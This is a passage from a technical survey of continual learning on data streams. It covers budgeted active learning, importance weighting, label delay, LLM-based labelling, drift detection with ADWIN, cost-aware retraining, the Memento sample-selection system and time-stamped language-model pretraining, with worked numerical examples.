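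A second reason is that the old weights can be a poor starting point. With 40% or less of the old photos, a model that continued from its earlier weights did better than one retrained from scratch on the same data. At 60%, retraining from scratch did better, and at 80% it reached 78.9%, against 75.7% for plain replay.

The remedy has two parts. Early in each task, the method leaves the 20% of parameters with the strongest gradient signals unchanged and resets the rest halfway to their values from before the task. It then averages the weights over the remaining steps and uses that average as the final model. With 200 stored photos per class, this raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.5%, with about the same training time as plain replay. In a separate test at the same memory size, averaging alone reached 72.3%, resetting alone 70.8% and the two together 73.6%. Resetting alone did no better than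 plain replay, so a lost ability to learn is probably only part of the problem.

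## Choosing which examples to label

In most of the experiments so far, each example arrived with its label. On a real stream, people have to supply the labels and their time is limited, so the learner needs a rule for choosing which examples they label. Active learning means choosing these examples so that the model learns more from each one. In pool-based active learning, the learner can search a fixed collection of unlabelled data repeatedly. In stream-based active learning, or selective sampling, each item appears once, and the learner must request its label immediately or skip it.

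Some systems decide on a batch of examples at a time instead of on each one as it arrives. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), a study of the channels in which car windows slide, takes 3,000 candidates at a time. It selects 1,000 for labeling, the 750 with the most uncertain predictions and 250 others at random, and discards the rest.

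### An uncertainty threshold with a budget

A simple rule asks for a label whenever the model's highest class probability is below some threshold. A fixed threshold works badly on a stream, because a model that grows more confident stops asking, while a sudden change can use up the budget in a short time. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021) describes a threshold $\tau$ that moves by a small step $s$. In outline, the rule works like this:

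1. If the learner has already bought more labels than its budget allows for the items so far, let the item go.
2. Otherwise, if the model's highest class probability is below $\tau$, ask for the label and lower the threshold to $\tau(1-s)$.
3. If the probability is $\tau$ or more, let the item go and raise the threshold to $\tau(1+s)$.

With $\tau = 0.80$ and $s = 0.05$, a photo with a top probability of 0.70 gets a label, and the threshold falls to 0.76. The next photo, at 0.78, gets no label, and the threshold rises to 0.798. When the data changes and many predictions become uncertain, the threshold falls, so only the most uncertain items get labels.

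With equal steps up and down, the threshold settles only when the learner asks about half of the items. For a smaller budget, the cap in the first step therefore does most of the rationing. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, build the budget into the threshold itself. If $r$ is the target share of labels, $u_t$ the number bought before time $t$ and $H$ a constant, the learner uses the rate

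$$\tilde r_t = r + \frac{rt - u_t}{H}$$

and asks if the current score is among the top $\tilde r_t$ of recent scores. Suppose the target is 10%, the learner has bought only 80 labels by time 1,000, and $H = 200$. The rate rises to 20% until the learner catches up. The rule doesn't need to know how long the stream is.

Huzaifa and colleagues use this rule to decide when to ask for a label. Their model adapts to unfamiliar pictures that arrive in batches of 64, and it can get one label in some batches. They request labels in batches with many confident predictions, because they expect the model to use a correction reliably then. Within the batch, they pick the picture on which the model's prediction differs most from that of a smoothed average of its recent versions. With one label per five batches, or 320 pictures, the error on the ImageNet-R test set fell from 58.0% to 53.9%, and on ImageNet-K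 from 66.8% to 59.1%. The timing contributed less. With one label per two batches, their full method beat an older selection rule with evenly spaced labels by 0.4 points on one network and 1.1 on another.

### Why some queries should be random

A rule that selects examples for labeling only when the model is uncertain will miss mistakes the model makes with confidence. Suppose a model learned in 2008 to label pictures of phones "phone", and the correct label later becomes "camera" when the phone is taking a photo. The model still assigns 99% probability to "phone", so the rule never selects these pictures for labeling and the mistake goes uncorrected.

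Random queries fix this. *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2011) presents query strategies for changes that can occur anywhere among the possible inputs. One way to add randomness, also used in *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget*, is to multiply the confidence threshold by a random number with an average of 1. If the threshold is 0.8 and the random number has a standard deviation of 0.1, an item at 99% confidence has about a 0.9% chance of being queried.

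Random queries find rare changes slowly. If the kind of photo that changed makes up 2% of the stream and the learner randomly samples 1% of its confident predictions for labeling, it gets on average one relevant label per 5,000 arrivals.

### Correcting a biased sample

Selecting uncertain items for labelling makes the labelled set unrepresentative of the stream. Suppose 1,000 items arrive, 900 easy and 100 hard. The model is wrong on 2% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, and the learner labels every hard item and each easy item with probability 0.1.

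| | Items | Errors | Expected labels | Expected labelled errors | Weight per label | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 | 90 | 1.8 | 10 | 18 |
| Hard | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 58 | 190 | 41.8 | | 58 |

The labelled set suggests an error rate of 41.8/190, or 22%, but the true rate is 5.8%. The repair is to weight each label by one over the probability $p_t$ with which the learner asked for it. Each labelled easy item then stands for ten, and the estimate comes back to 5.8%. In general, let $Q_t$ be 1 if the learner asked about item $t$ and 0 if it did not. To estimate the average loss of a model $h$ over $T$ arrivals, the learner adds up the weighted losses of the labelled items alone and divides by $T$:

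$$\hat L(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\,:\,Q_t=1}\frac{\ell(h(x_t), y_t)}{p_t}$$

An item with loss $\ell$ adds $\ell/p_t$ to the sum with probability $p_t$ and nothing otherwise, so it adds $\ell$ on average and the estimate is unbiased.

Weighting cannot correct the estimate if some items have no chance of being labelled. If the learner never requested labels for easy items, the formula would give 4%, because the 18 errors on those items would be missing. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, note that any rule can avoid this by choosing an item at random with some small probability.

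The price is variance. When the learner asks about easy items with probability 0.1, each labelled easy error counts as ten errors, so a few lucky or unlucky draws move the estimate a lot. For the example, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Chance of labelling an easy item | Expected labels | Standard error, weighted estimate | Standard error, same number of random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
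| 1 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 109 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

At 0.1, choosing hard items gives a slightly better estimate than random labelling. At 0.01, the estimate is about twice as bad as with random labelling, because labelling a single error on an easy item adds ten points to it.

### The guarantee

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved that a learner using these weights ends up with the best available model. Let $H$ now be a finite set of candidate models, with losses between 0 and 1, and suppose that the learner never asks with a probability below $p_{\min}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted estimate for every candidate is within

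$$\frac{\sqrt 2}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of its true loss. The gap shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so the candidate with the lowest weighted loss approaches the best one in the set. Some earlier active learners had no such guarantee and could settle on a worse model even with unlimited labels.

The bound accounts for the variance through the factor $1/p_{\min}$. With $p_{\min} = 0.1$, the bound is ten times wider than if the learner labelled everything, so it needs 100 times as many arrivals to reach the same width. This is a worst case, and the increase in the example above is much smaller. The theorem also assumes that all items are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. When the stream shifts, the weights still correct for which items the learner chose to label, but the estimate averages over old and new data.

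Beygelzimer and colleagues set the probability of requesting a label by how much the candidate models disagree. The learner keeps every candidate that still performs well on the labels so far, and $p_t$ is the largest difference in loss that any two of them could have on the new item. If they all agree, the learner requests no label. The number of labels then grows roughly as $L^*T + \sqrt{T\ln|H|}$, where $L^*$ is the loss of the best candidate. If the best candidate still makes many errors, the learner must keep requesting labels for a constant share of the stream. A matching lower bound shows that no active learner can avoid this in general.

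In a test on 2,000 handwritten 3s and 5s, the learner did about as well as one trained on all the labels while using under a third of them. A simpler version, which measures disagreement among ten decision trees and sets $p_{\min}$ to 0.1, used 40% to 82% of the labels on five other datasets. Its error rates ranged from 3.1 points lower than full labelling to 0.8 points higher. These comparisons leave out a learner trained on the same number of randomly chosen labels, which might also have come close to full labelling.

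The same weights can go into the training loss, but this doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting the loss improved linear regression, where each example affects the whole fitted line and too many hard examples pull the line away from the rest of the data. For neural networks, it was ineffective or even harmful. A large network can fit the hard examples with little effect on its other predictions, and training on more of them seems to improve its results on new data. It makes sense to store each label's query probability and use the weights to measure accuracy, but to test whether they help training before using them there.

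### Queries that neglect old tasks

Uncertainty rules also favour whatever is new in the stream, which can increase forgetting. Park, Park and Lee (2025), in *Active Learning for Continual Learning*, found that standard query rules sometimes did worse than random querying on a class-incremental version of CIFAR-100. The rules selected examples that taught the model features only the new task used, and the model lost features that earlier tasks depended on.

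AccuACL uses Fisher information to judge which parameters matter. It computes one Fisher profile from the replay memory and another from the new unlabelled data, then mixes them. The memory's weight in the mixture, $\lambda$, is the share of all data so far that came from earlier tasks, so it is 0.9 in the tenth of ten equal tasks. To choose $b$ examples to label, AccuACL first picks the $2b$ new examples whose profiles are closest in shape to the mixture, then keeps the $b$ whose profiles have the largest values. Averaged over four continual-learning methods and three image datasets, AccuACL improved accuracy by 23.8% and reduced forgetting by 17.0% relative to standard rules.

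### Streams with very few labels

A learner can also train on the items without labels. *Continual Learning on a Diet* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three streams under a fixed compute budget, with the items to label chosen at random. ImageNet10k, 9.8 million photos in 9,459 classes, was split into 20 class-incremental tasks, with 1% of the labels and 500 training steps per task. CLOC, the stream of geotagged photos, had 0.5% of labels and 1,000 steps, and CGLM, the landmark photos in upload order, had 5% and 600 steps.

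Each ImageNet10k task has only about 4,900 labelled photos, so ordinary replay starts to overfit after about 400 steps, when the model has trained on each photo dozens of times. Methods built for unlabelled data underfit instead. CaSSLe, for example, was designed for 500 passes over each task and learns very little in 500 steps.

Zhang and colleagues' method, DietCL, divides its steps equally among three kinds of training:

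- On new unlabelled photos, the network fills in hidden patches of each picture.
- On new labelled photos, it learns to tell the current task's classes apart, ignoring all other classes.
- On a memory of all labelled photos so far, balanced by task, it learns to tell all classes apart.

Once the budget exceeds a set threshold, the remaining steps all go to the memory. Final accuracy, in percent, was:

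| Method | ImageNet10k | CLOC | CGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaSSLe | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Replay | 14.9 | 4.6 | 22.8 |
| DietCL | 16.8 | 6.0 | 24.3 |
| Training on all data together | 18.2 | 8.6 | 38.2 |

On ImageNet10k, the unlabelled photos account for 0.9 points, about half, of the gain over replay. The rest comes almost entirely from learning the new classes separately. Raising the share of labels from 0.5% to 5% clearly helped, but raising it from 5% to 10% did not, because 500 steps were too few to use the extra labels.

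Unlabelled data seems to help more as labels get scarcer. *SLeDGe* (2026) links similar items in a graph and learns from both labelled and unlabelled ones. Across 12 datasets, its average relative improvement in accuracy over its competitors was 31.7% with 0.1% of the labels and 14.8% with 1%.

### Labels that arrive late

Active learning research usually assumes that a label arrives as soon as the learner requests it. But a bank may confirm a fraud only after a dispute and a loan default only after months, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out. If the delay is unrelated to the item or the model, accuracy estimates are out of date but otherwise unbiased. They become biased if whether a label arrives depends on the model's own decision, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the loans it approved.

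*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much label delay hurts plain replay on CLOC. Its remedy, shown in the last column, is to replay stored examples that resemble the newest photos.

| Delay in steps | Plain replay, accuracy (%) | Replay of similar examples, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | – |
| 10 | 15.8 | 17.3 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 14.2 |
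| 100 | 11.7 | 13.1 |

A delay of ten steps is only 1,280 photos in a stream of 39 million, yet it accounts for half of the loss. The world can't have changed much in that time, so the more likely reason is that photos with the same label arrive in bursts, which lets a model with fresh labels score well by repeating recent answers. Part of the loss therefore comes from removing this shortcut, not from losing knowledge about images.

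Csaba and colleagues tried to make up for the delay with 12 methods that train on new photos before their labels arrive, including training on the model's own guesses. With equal compute, none beat plain replay on the three larger datasets. The DietCL results seem to conflict with this, but DietCL's stream had too few labels to fill a supervised learner's training steps. When labels are only delayed, they all arrive eventually, so there is always fresh labelled data to train on.

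Replaying similar examples takes almost no extra compute. For each new photo, the program finds the stored examples whose true label matches the model's prediction and draws one with a probability that rises with its similarity to the photo. These examples replace the newest labelled batch, which is already out of date. This recovered 87% to 100% of the lost accuracy on CGLM but only 16% to 33% on CLOC. It made almost no difference on Yearbook, a small set of school portraits in which the delay covered up to a third of the stream. Replacing the newest labelled batch with random stored examples also helped a good deal on CGLM.

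How much a label delay matters depends on how fast the data changes. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the length of the change. If a change takes 10,000 items, a delay of 2,500 gives a ratio of 0.25, and most labels still describe the current situation when they arrive. At a ratio of 2, the old situation is gone before its labels arrive. After a sudden change, the learner has no labels from the new situation until the delay has passed, a period *DT-GOL* (2026) calls blind adaptation. With a delay of 500 items and a change at item 5,000, this period lasts until item 5,500.

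Label delay also makes a query rule waste requests on similar items. If a new kind of item makes up 5% of the stream and labels arrive 500 items late, an uncertainty rule can request labels for 25 of these items before the first label arrives. Huzaifa and colleagues found that methods like theirs lose accuracy sharply when labels come late.

### Labels from other models

Language models now label data so cheaply that carefully choosing which examples to label may no longer be worthwhile. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares active learning using human annotators with labelling by a GPT model, for detecting hate speech on TikTok. The 530 human labels cost 44 dollars, while the GPT model labelled 25,000 items for 29 dollars, about one-seventieth of the price per label. Classifiers trained on the 25,000 machine labels scored 0.048 to 0.068 higher on macro-F1 (F1 averaged over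 the classes) for three of four base models. For the fourth, they scored about the same, and a full set of human labels still did better than the machine labels. Among human labels, choosing examples by uncertainty beat choosing at random by only 0.002 to 0.026.

Collecting more labels from a model can't correct an error it makes every time, so several systems send doubtful items to people. In *ACT as Human* (2025), one model labels everything, a second estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people review the labels most likely to be wrong. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) instead combines the answers of several small language models, treats disagreement between them as a sign of an unreliable label, and gets results comparable to human annotation.

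*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds. Items below the first go to a cheap language model, those between the two go to a slower reasoning model, and the rest go to people. It sets the thresholds on a calibration sample with known answers so that the labelling error stays below a chosen limit with high probability. This method cut labelling costs by 78.5%. The error guarantee holds for any data distribution, provided new items resemble the calibration sample, so on a stream someone has to keep renewing that sample.

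Human labels remain useful for measuring accuracy even where a model does most of the labelling. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) concerns developers who need to know whether an update made a language model better or worse. A model judge grades every answer, people grade a few, and the difference between them corrects the judge:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\hat y_t + \frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,(y_t - \hat y_t)\Big]$$

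Here $\hat y_t$ is the judge's grade and $y_t$ the human one. Suppose the judge passes 820 of 1,000 answers, and people check 100 at random. They find six wrong answers that the judge passed and one right answer that it failed. The correction is −5 points, which lowers the estimate from 82% to 77%. The correction also works when people are more likely to check some answers than others, as long as the developer knows those probabilities. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, this kind of correction reduces the human labels needed by at most half.

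## Distribution shift and how much of the past to keep

Old examples benefit a learner only while they improve its performance on future data. When a stream changes, some stored examples become useless and others harmful, depending on what changed and how fast.

### Three kinds of change

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answers don't. In CLEAR, for instance, "computer" is still the right label for a photo of an old PowerBook, even though newer computers look different. Replaying that photo uses training steps and some of the model's capacity, but it doesn't contradict the new photos.

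In label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the examples within each class look the same as before. Suppose that 5% of the coughing patients at a clinic have flu in summer and 30% in winter. In both seasons, 80% of the flu patients and 20% of the others have a fever. The chance that a coughing patient with a fever has flu is then 17% in summer and 63% in winter. A model trained on summer records would miss many winter cases, but reweighting the records corrects this. If each flu record counts 6 times (30/5) and each other record 0.74 times (70/95), the summer data also gives 63%.

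Concept drift changes the correct answer for the same input. Suppose 900 stored photos of a phone taking a picture have the label "phone", and then people start to label such photos "camera". After 100 photos arrive with the new label, a model that trains on all 1,000 gives "phone" a probability of 90%. Reweighting the classes can't fix this, because the old labels are now wrong for these photos. The learner has to drop or relabel the old photos, or give the model each example's date as an extra input.

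*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares two learners that take the same number of training steps. One trains on data from every task so far. The other resets its weights at the start of each task and trains on that task alone. The score is accuracy on the current task, averaged over the run, so forgetting an old task doesn't directly lower it. The researchers made two sets of streams from CIFAR-10, one by scrambling the pixels in a central patch and the other by giving random new labels to a share of the photos. Old data did more lasting harm when the labels changed than when the pixels did.

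Training on everything scored higher than starting afresh on CLEAR, whose classes change slowly (68.1% against 46.5%). Starting afresh scored higher on a sequence of five unrelated image datasets (47.0% against 43.0%). It also had a higher success rate on ten simulated robot tasks (51% against 27%), although both robot figures varied by more than 30 points.

Old data also gives a learner a head start, so the better choice depends on how long each task lasts. Let $\Delta$ be the extra error that a learner accumulates before it settles at its final accuracy, and let $I$ be the amount by which old data raises the final error. If $I$ is positive, old data becomes a net loss once a task lasts longer than

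$$N_{\max} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fresh}} - \Delta_{\text{all}}}{I}$$

steps. For example, if the fresh learner accumulates 400 units of extra error, the other accumulates 100, and old data leaves the final error 0.05 higher, the break-even point is 300/0.05, or 6,000 steps. On CLEAR, $I$ was close to zero. Raising the steps per task from 3,000 to 12,000 halved the advantage of old data, from 21.6 points to 10, but never reversed it. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of old data there, because few practitioners would reset the weights every time new photos arrive.

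### How long a window

A simple way to limit the past is a window that holds the last $w$ examples. Suppose that a learner wants to track a mean that rises by $d$ per step, and that each observation equals the current mean plus noise with variance $s^2$. Averaging $w$ observations reduces the noise variance to $s^2/w$. But the observations are on average $(w-1)/2$ steps old, so the estimate lags behind by $d(w-1)/2$. The expected squared error is the noise plus the square of the lag:

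$$\frac{s^2}{w} + \frac{d^2(w-1)^2}{4}$$

For $s = 1$ and $d = 0.01$, this gives:

| Window $w$ | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.245 | 0.26 |

The best window is about $(2s^2/d^2)^{1/3}$, which is 27 here. Because of the cube root, it is fairly insensitive to the speed of drift, and drift eight times faster shrinks it only to a quarter of its size. Without drift, the lag term vanishes and the learner should keep everything.

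The best window depends on the pattern of drift as well as its speed. If the mean moves up or down at random by about 0.01 at each step, many of the moves cancel out. The lag term is then about $d^2w/3$, and the best window is about $\sqrt{3}\,s/d$, or 173 observations.

Lanzillota and colleagues found the same dependence for windows that count whole tasks. With many tasks, the best window covers all of them if the ideal weights stay within a bounded region, only the current task if they move steadily in one direction, and a limited number of recent tasks if they wander at random. One task is best under steady drift because it already contains many examples. In their simulations of random drift, the best window fell from 173 tasks to 17, 2 and 1 as task length rose from 1 step to 10, 100 and 1,000.

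In practice nobody knows $d$ in advance, and different parts of a stream drift at different speeds. A recency-weighted reservoir has the same problem, because its admission probability fixes how fast it discards old data.

### Detecting a change with ADWIN

A fixed window suits a stream that drifts steadily, but many streams stay the same for a long time and then jump. A drift detector lets the window grow during quiet periods and cuts it after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà published a widely used detector, ADWIN, in 2007. It monitors one number between 0 and 1 for each example, such as 1 if the model made an error and 0 if it did not. For each example, it works like this:

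1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Try the ways of cutting the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$, and compare the averages of the two parts.
3. If the averages differ by at least $\varepsilon$ for some cut, drop the oldest values and return to step 2. Otherwise wait for the next example.

The bound depends on the sizes of the parts, on $n = n_0 + n_1$, and on a tolerance $\delta$ for false alarms:

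$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\Big)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of 800 items, then a change raises its error rate to 30%. With $\delta = 0.05$, ADWIN's bound is 0.25 after 100 more items, so a difference of 0.20 does not count as a change. After 200 it is 0.19, which is low enough for ADWIN to drop the old part. If the observed error rates match the true ones exactly, ADWIN detects the change after about 170 items.

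If the mean has not changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\delta$ at each step. At $\delta = 0.05$, this bound allows up to 50,000 false alarms in a million items, though it is conservative and the real number is much smaller. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.001 reduces false alarms but delays the alarm in the example from about 170 items to about 250. The guarantee also assumes that the items are independent, so a burst of hard photos can look like a change.

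Small changes can go undetected for a long time. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 100% on a group that makes up 2% of the stream, its overall error rate rises by only 1.8 points, and ADWIN would need more than 20,000 further items to react. Some systems store several models and switch between them when a detector raises an alarm. Lourenço, Gama and colleagues point out in *Bridging Streaming Continual Learning via In-Context Large Tabular Models* that these systems never re-evaluate their stored models if no alarm comes.

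Dropping old data can also be the wrong response when errors rise. The cause may be unfamiliar inputs, in which case the old examples are still correct and worth replaying. Before deleting anything, the learner could compare the labels of recent inputs with those of similar stored examples. If they match, the correct labels for such inputs have probably not changed.

### Whether retraining is worth its price

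Researchers usually judge detectors by how fast they react and how often they raise false alarms. As *When to Retrain* (2026) notes, this leaves out the cost of retraining, limits on the retraining budget, and the delay before a new model reaches its users. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the cost of retraining and the cost of errors into one sum:

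$$\text{total cost} = \alpha \times (\text{number of retrainings}) + \sum_{t} (\text{error rate in period } t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the ratio of the cost of retraining once to the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. It might be low for a team that fine-tunes a small model and high for one that must revalidate a medical system.

Their method, UPF, predicts how accurate models will be in the future, including models that nobody has trained yet. It fits a linear regression to the accuracy of past models on later data, using the training period, the test period, the gap between them and some statistics of the shift. It then estimates the future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, and takes whichever has the lower 95th percentile, so a risky option has to look clearly better. The main experiments used only about seven past periods to fit the regression. The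 table shows results on Australian electricity prices, where the model predicts whether the price will rise or fall:

| Rule | Retrainings, $\alpha = 0.9$ | Accuracy (%) | Total cost | Retrainings, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Accuracy (%) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarms | 1.0 | 70 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 70 | 2.47 |
| CARA, an earlier cost-aware rule | 0.0 | 65 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 66 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 68 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 75 | 2.24 |
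| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 66 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 83 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrains equally often at both retraining costs because its bound doesn't depend on the cost. When the cost is high, the best policy here is never to retrain. When it is low, UPF retrains more often than the other rules but less than half as often as the best policy.

Across a range of prices, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. On two datasets of online reviews, UPF and CARA differed by less than half a percent. The largest gain was on wildlife photos, where UPF's cost was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for the best ADWIN setting and 2.50 for the best schedule in hindsight.

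A rule that weighs the cost of retraining can also retrain too rarely. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tests such a rule on 13 streams against one that ignores the cost but can also alert a person or return to an earlier model. When the cost of retraining was low, the cost-aware rule did better on 10 of the 13 streams. When the cost was high, it almost stopped retraining on two streams, and its accuracy there fell to 43% and 25%. Part of the problem is that the rule sets its threshold from the time between drift alarms, and each retraining changes when the next alarm comes.

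Retraining on a slow schedule wastes less than one might expect. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) follows a model over nine years, from 2010 to 2018. Average AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.661 with yearly retraining and 0.641 with updates only after drift. The paper reports costs of 45 units for yearly retraining and 12 for updates after drift, counting 5 for a retraining and 1 for a recalibration (a smaller adjustment to the model's probabilities). But it lists one retraining and two recalibrations for the second policy, which would cost 7. With either figure, updating only after drift was cheaper but lowered AUC by 0.02, and whether the saving is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong ranking does.

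### Memento and video streaming

All of these rules assume that retraining helps, but it may not if the training data is badly chosen. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) studies Puffer, a research service that streams live television. A model predicts how long the next piece of video will take to arrive, and Puffer uses the prediction to choose the picture quality. Puffer's team retrained the model every day on a million random samples from the past two weeks. Over almost 900 days, this improved picture quality by 0.17% and cut stalling time by 4.17%, compared with a model trained only once, in February 2019. In some months, streams using the retrained model stalled twice as much as those using the old one.

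Dietmüller and colleagues blame the random samples. Most viewing sessions are alike, while stalls come from many different rare conditions, each with few samples. Their system, Memento, therefore keeps samples from sparse regions of the data. Each day it does the following:

1. Pool the stored samples with the new ones and group similar samples into batches of 256.
2. For each batch, collect the distribution of the model's predictions and the distribution of the real arrival times. Compare every pair of batches on both, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.
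3. Compute the density around each batch $b$ from its distances $d(b,b')$ to all batches in the pool $B$:

$$\hat\rho(b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,|B|}\sum_{b' \in B}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d(b,b')^2}{2h^2}\Big)$$

4. Until the pool is back to a million samples, discard one batch at a time, choosing it with a probability proportional to $\exp(\hat\rho(b)/T)$, and update the densities.
5. Retrain if the pool now covers enough ground that it did not cover at the last training.

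In step 3, the bandwidth $h$ is 0.1, so a batch at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.61 and one at distance 0.3 has a weight of only 0.01. The program computes one density from the predictions and one from the arrival times and uses the lower of the two, so a batch counts as rare if either its predictions or its arrival time is unusual. The temperature $T$ in step 4 is 0.01, which makes the program 7.4 times as likely to discard a batch with a density of 0.30 as one with 0.28. Some randomness is necessary because corrupted samples also look rare, and a rule that always kept the rarest batches would collect them.

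For step 5, Memento computes the relative coverage increase. If $\hat\rho_{\text{now}}$ is the density under the current pool and $\hat\rho_{\text{old}}$ the density under the pool used for the last training, it is

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{\sum_b \max\big(\hat\rho_{\text{now}}(b) - \hat\rho_{\text{old}}(b),\, 0\big)}{\sum_b \hat\rho_{\text{now}}(b)}$$

Suppose that three batches have densities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 now and had densities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.02 before. Only the third has gained, by 0.08, so the increase is 0.08 divided by the current total of 0.50, or 16%. Memento retrains when the increase exceeds 10%, so it would retrain in this case. (The paper prints a minimum in the formula for the increase, but its stated range of 0 to 1 requires a maximum.)

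Memento ran on Puffer for 292 days, during which its viewers watched about 10.8 years of video. Its streams were stalled about 0.20% of the time, compared with 0.24% for the 2019 model, which the paper reports as a 14% reduction. Picture quality was 0.14% lower with Memento. Memento retrained four times in the first eight days and three times in the following nine months. Results varied widely from day to day, and on some days streams using the old model stalled less.

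The paper also states that Memento's improvement was 3.5 times that of daily retraining. This comparison is indirect, because Puffer stopped running the daily-retrained model 17 days after Memento's deployment began, so the two improvements come from different years. It is much clearer that Memento reduces retraining than how much it improves on random samples.

A variant with $T = 0$, which always discards the densest batch, cut stalls by about as much but lowered picture quality by 4.4% and retrained 14 times. Its coverage kept rising as it collected rarer and rarer samples, which kept triggering retraining. In replays of old Puffer data, discarding low-loss samples instead of those from dense regions gave at best half of Memento's improvement on the hardest cases, and small changes in settings removed the gain.

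Memento is better suited to new inputs than to concept drift. Fresh samples quickly replace outdated ones in dense regions, but an outdated sample in a sparse region can stay for months because few others resemble it. Dietmüller and colleagues accept this because a lost rare sample is hard to replace. Memento also measures the densities of predictions and arrival times separately, so it can miss a change that only alters which arrival time goes with which prediction.

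### Eleven years of web pages

A language model learns about thousands of subjects that change at different speeds, so a single window is unlikely to suit them all. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TiC-LM* with 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then on about 2.9 billion tokens at each later one. One run took the tokens for each later snapshot only from the newest text, another took half from the newest snapshot and half from all earlier ones, and a third took an equal share from every snapshot so far. By the last snapshot, the equal split left less than 1% of the tokens for new text.

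For comparison, the researchers retrained a model from scratch about every two years, which took 2.6 times as many tokens in total. The table shows each model's loss minus that of a model trained from scratch on all 114 snapshots, so lower is better and a negative number means a lower loss than that model's. Except in the first column, the test text dates from about the same time as the model's latest training data.

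| Training data | Web, earlier months | Web, same month | Stack Overflow | PyTorch manual | Mathematics questions | NumPy manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest snapshot only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.045 | −0.002 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Half newest, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.008 | 0.038 |
| Equal share for every snapshot | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.119 | −0.025 | 0.038 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.057 | −0.028 | 0.008 |

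On general web text, the half-and-half run nearly eliminated forgetting and stayed close to the best score on current text. With a peak learning rate that fell each month, it matched or beat repeated retraining on almost every measure of general web text while using 62% fewer tokens.

Replay made the model worse on Stack Overflow, a programming question-and-answer site, and on the manual of PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016. Much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch. Replay helped on mathematics questions and on the manual of NumPy, a numerical library whose roots go back to 1995. For mathematics, the most useful snapshots were from before February 2016. This looks more like the crawls containing less useful mathematical text over time than like the answers changing.

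A sensible response is to set the share of replay separately for each subject. *Replay on Demand* does this by replaying text that the model has started to forget. But it measures forgetting against the original model, so it would also preserve outdated answers, such as instructions for an old version of PyTorch.

Some knowledge needs no replay because it keeps appearing in new web data. On tests of facts from Wikipedia, models often did best on a given month's facts years after they had trained on that month's snapshot, even without replay. All of these time-stamped tests measure how well a model predicts text. The researchers tried to build versions that measure accuracy, but the differences between methods were too small to separate from noise.

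### Scores that reward copying

When a stream has no fixed test set, researchers often use test-then-train scoring, in which the model predicts the labels of the next examples, then receives the true labels and trains on them. The average accuracy of these predictions, called online accuracy, is meant to show how quickly a model adapts. But a model can also score well by repeating recent labels if photos with the same label arrive in bursts, as they seem to on CLOC. If the photos come in runs of five from the same place, predicting the previous photo's label is right four times out of five.

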